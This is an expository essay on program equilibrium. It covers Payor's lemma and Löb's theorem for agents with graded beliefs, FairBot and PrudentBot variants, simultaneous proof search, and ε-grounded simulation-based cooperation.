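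A further question is whether a reasonable agent with graded beliefs can satisfy them. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* (Kumar, 2023) argues that the agent of the 2013 probabilistic logic does. Under that logic's reflection principle, the agent is certain of every true statement that one of its probabilities lies strictly between two bounds. So if it is certain of C, it is also certain that it gives C a probability above 0.9, which yields necessitation. If it is certain of A → B, it gives B at least the probability it gives A, and Kumar concludes that it is also certain of Bel_0.9 A → Bel_0.9 B.

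Kumar's argument treats "the theory proves C" and "the agent is certain of C" as interchangeable, and Demski objected that they aren't. One counterexample is the sentence "I give this sentence a probability below 1". If the agent gave it a probability below 1, it would be certain that it had done so, and therefore certain of the sentence, which is a contradiction. So the agent must give the sentence probability 1, which makes it certain of a sentence that is false and not provable. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused, but stood by some of its core intuitions.

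Much of the argument survives if we replace "provable" with "certain" throughout, so that the lemma's conclusion is that the agent is certain of C. But if A and B both have a probability of exactly 0.9, the agent can't tell from the reflection principle whether they reach the threshold, so it might think that A does and B doesn't. We could close this gap by requiring the agent to be certain that its probabilities obey Demski's second rule. The existence proof from 2013 seems to allow this, because the agent's actual probabilities do obey that rule.

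### Three agents with different thresholds

Kumar applies the lemma to agents that demand different degrees of confidence. Suppose that the agents share the same probabilities, and that their thresholds are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95. The highest of these goes into the statement that all three consider:

S: if we are at least 95% confident that everyone cooperates, then everyone cooperates.

The first agent cooperates if it gives S a probability of at least 0.6, the second if it gives S at least 0.8, and the third if it gives S at least 0.95. If S has a probability of at least 0.95, all three cooperate, so Bel_0.95(S) → E follows from the agents' code. Since S is the sentence Bel_0.95(E) → E, the lemma gives E.

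We can also see directly why these agents can't all be confident of failure. Suppose they gave E a probability of 0. They would be certain that they are not 95% confident of E. That makes the first part of S false, so they would also be certain of S. By their rules, all three would then cooperate, and their certainty that the group will fail would be wrong.

A reader of Kumar's post extended the result to unreliable agents. If each agent that meets its threshold cooperates with a probability of at least 0.9, all three cooperate with a probability of at least 0.7, because their chances of failing add up to at most 0.3. The method gives some assurance whenever each agent's reliability is above two thirds. Demski pointed out that this conclusion is weaker. The theory proves that the agents are confident of cooperation to that degree, which is reassuring only if their probabilities are accurate.

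### The same rule against a defector

Agents using this strategy can cooperate with a defector, although Kumar describes it as a formal version of "I will only cooperate if there are no defectors". If DefectBot replaces the third agent, the theory refutes E, so the other two agents give E a probability of 0 and are certain that they aren't 95% confident of it. S is then certain, just as before, and both agents cooperate with DefectBot, which always defects.

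Commenters on Critch's post had noticed that an agent acting on a proof of □E → E would also cooperate if it could prove that E has no proof, since the implication would then hold trivially. They also pointed out that a consistent theory can never prove that a statement has no proof. That is correct for provability, so Payor's rule is safe in PA, but an agent with degrees of belief can look up its own probability for E and see that it is low.

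We might also require the agent to be confident that the others cooperate. This protects it from DefectBot but allows mutual defection again, because two agents that are each certain the other will defect fail the new requirement and defect, as both expected. The lemma guarantees cooperation between agents that follow its rule, but it does not make the rule safe to follow for agents with degrees of belief.

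Limits on proof length create a similar risk. In Critch's sketch, the agent searches through long proofs for a proof of "if E has a short proof, then E". If the search limit is far enough above the limit for a short proof, the agent can prove that E has no short proof. That makes the conditional trivially true, so the agent would cooperate with DefectBot. The search must therefore be long enough to allow cooperation but too short to prove that E has no short proof.

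### What the lemma does not repair

Demski returned to the comparison in November 2025, using everyday words for the formulas: □C is belief, □C → C is reliability, and □(□C → C) is trust. In these terms, the internal form of Löb's theorem is that trust implies belief. Payor's lemma lets us prove C if we can prove that trust implies C. Löb's theorem is often read as bad news, because one can trust one's belief in C only if one already believes C. But designers can also use the theorem, by picking a desirable C and arranging for C to be true if it is provable.

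He objects to cooperation built on Löb's theorem for two reasons. First, it doesn't carry over to degrees of belief, for the reasons given in the previous section. Second, it depends too heavily on which theory each agent uses. An agent that is nearly sure PA and PA+1 are both sound shouldn't care much which one it reasons in, yet the choice can determine whether agents cooperate. PrudentBot, for instance, cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA but defects against one that uses PA+1.

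Demski thinks Payor's lemma looks better suited to uncertainty, but the rule Critch drew from it works only for a known game in which someone has already defined what counts as cooperating. Demski wanted a procedure that could handle any decision. He tried to model one on the search for actions that provably have good results, but couldn't see how to extend it to probabilities. The outcome also still depends on which theory each bot uses for its proofs. Since Payor's rule and FairBot's are equivalent in PA, PrudentBot treats them alike, and moving either one to PA+1 has the same effect.

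A reply to Demski argued that □C → C is better described as hope than as "reliability". If C is bad, acting so that belief in C makes C true is a harmful kind of fatalism, so the agent has to judge whether C is worth hoping for. That seems right, because Payor's lemma applies to defection as well as cooperation. If each program in a group defects when it can prove that the group's provable defection would imply its actual defection, the lemma shows that everyone defects. The designer therefore has to choose which outcome the programs aim for.

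### Attempts at a PrudentBot

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, and so does its reformulation. The author of *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* suggested a prudent version that considers two hypothetical cases. It cooperates if it can prove both that the opponent would cooperate given a proof that it cooperates, and that the opponent would defect given a proof that it defects:

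A ↔ □(□A → B) ∧ □(□¬A → ¬B).

This needs no third program such as DefectBot. But the author later found that it fails against FairBot. Even if there is a proof that A is false, FairBot defects only if there is no proof that A is true. PA can't rule out that both proofs exist, because it can't prove its own consistency.

The proposed agent in fact defects against everyone, including itself. At level 0 of the table used earlier to compute matches, PA is inconsistent and everything is provable, so the two checks require the opponent both to cooperate and to defect there, which no opponent can do. Moving the second check to PA+1, as in the original PrudentBot, turns the agent back into FairBot. PA+1 proves that PA has no proof that this agent defects, since such a proof would show that PA fails to prove something. The second hypothetical case therefore never arises, and every opponent passes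 the check.

Another reader proposed SharkBot, which adds the condition that a particular sentence be *possible*, meaning that PA doesn't refute it. FairBot can't cooperate with such a program, because it would need a proof that SharkBot cooperates, and hence a proof in PA that PA doesn't refute that sentence.

Late in 2026, the same author, writing as transhumanist_atom_understander, published *From modal agents to simultaneous proof search*, which blamed the form that modal agents share, where an agent cooperates if there is a proof and otherwise defects. The "otherwise" is awkward for a real program, which has to decide when to stop searching. *Cooperation with simultaneous proof search*, posted on 3 December, replaces this form with a search for two kinds of proof at once. The program cooperates if it first finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. It defects if it first finds a proof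 that, in a list of all PA's proofs, a proof of the opponent's defection comes before any proof of the program's own defection. If it finds neither, it runs forever. Two copies of the program cooperate with each other, and it defects against DefectBot, but it still fails to exploit CooperateBot.

### Running the opponent instead

As Barasz and colleagues point out, two programs that simply simulate each other never finish. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a small change that stops the regress, in a program he called ε-grounded FairBot. With some small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

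When two copies play with ε = 0.05, the first has a 5% chance of cooperating outright. Otherwise it runs the second copy, which has a 5% chance of cooperating outright and otherwise runs the first copy again, and so on. The chance that this continues past 100 levels is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, and the average number of levels is 1/0.05 = 20. The innermost program always cooperates, and each program above it copies that move, so both players cooperate with probability 1.

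This resembles Tit-for-Tat, with each level copying the move made one level further in. Mutual defection can't persist because the first move in the chain is to cooperate.

To check that the pair is an equilibrium, suppose a player submits a different program, which always halts and cooperates with probability q. The ε-grounded program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q. With the payoffs used earlier, a player gains 3 if the other cooperates and pays 1 to cooperate, so the new program earns on average

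3(ε + (1 − ε)q) − q = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q.

For ε = 0.05 this is 0.15 + 1.85q. A program that always defects earns 0.15, one that cooperates half the time earns 1.075, and one that always cooperates earns 2. No deviation earns more than 2 as long as ε is at most 2/3. If ε were 0.8, always defecting would earn 2.4, and the pair would no longer be an equilibrium.

Unlike FairBot, the program is slightly exploitable. Against DefectBot it cooperates 5% of the time, which lowers its average payoff by 0.05. Lowering ε to 0.001 reduces the loss to 0.001 but lengthens the average chain to 1,000 levels.

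The simple version fails with three players because each program has to run two others, each of which runs two more. At ε = 0.05, every program starts 1.9 further runs on average, so the number of runs tends to grow, and the computation has only about a 5% chance of ever finishing.

Emery Cooper, Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer addressed this in 2025 with more general programs. If all the programs can read the same random numbers, every branch can stop at the same depth, so the computation ends with probability 1. They prove that such programs can support essentially any outcome that gives each player at least the payoff the others could limit it to. That matches the range Tennenholtz obtained in 2004 with programs that compare source code. They also determine which outcomes are possible when each program has only its own random numbers. This range is wider than for Oesterheld's original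 program, even with two players, but they prove that simulation-based programs cannot cover Tennenholtz's full range in this case.

Simulation requires much less than proof search, because a program only has to run its opponent's code. It needs no formal theory and no proof that the code has some property. Twenty nested simulations are easy to run for simple programs, while a brute-force search through proofs of even 100 symbols is infeasible. But simulation requires that the opponent halt and be unable to tell a simulation from the real match. An opponent that could tell them apart would cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real match. A proof about the opponent's move in the real match avoids this problem.

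The two approaches are compatible. Suppose an ε-grounded FairBot meets a proof-based FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent is certain to cooperate. If the proof-based FairBot cooperates, the ε-grounded one does too, whether it cooperates outright or copies its opponent's move. So a proof that the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates would make the proof-based one cooperate, and the ε-grounded one would then cooperate as well. By Löb's theorem such a proof exists, so both programs cooperate, although only one of them looks for a proof.
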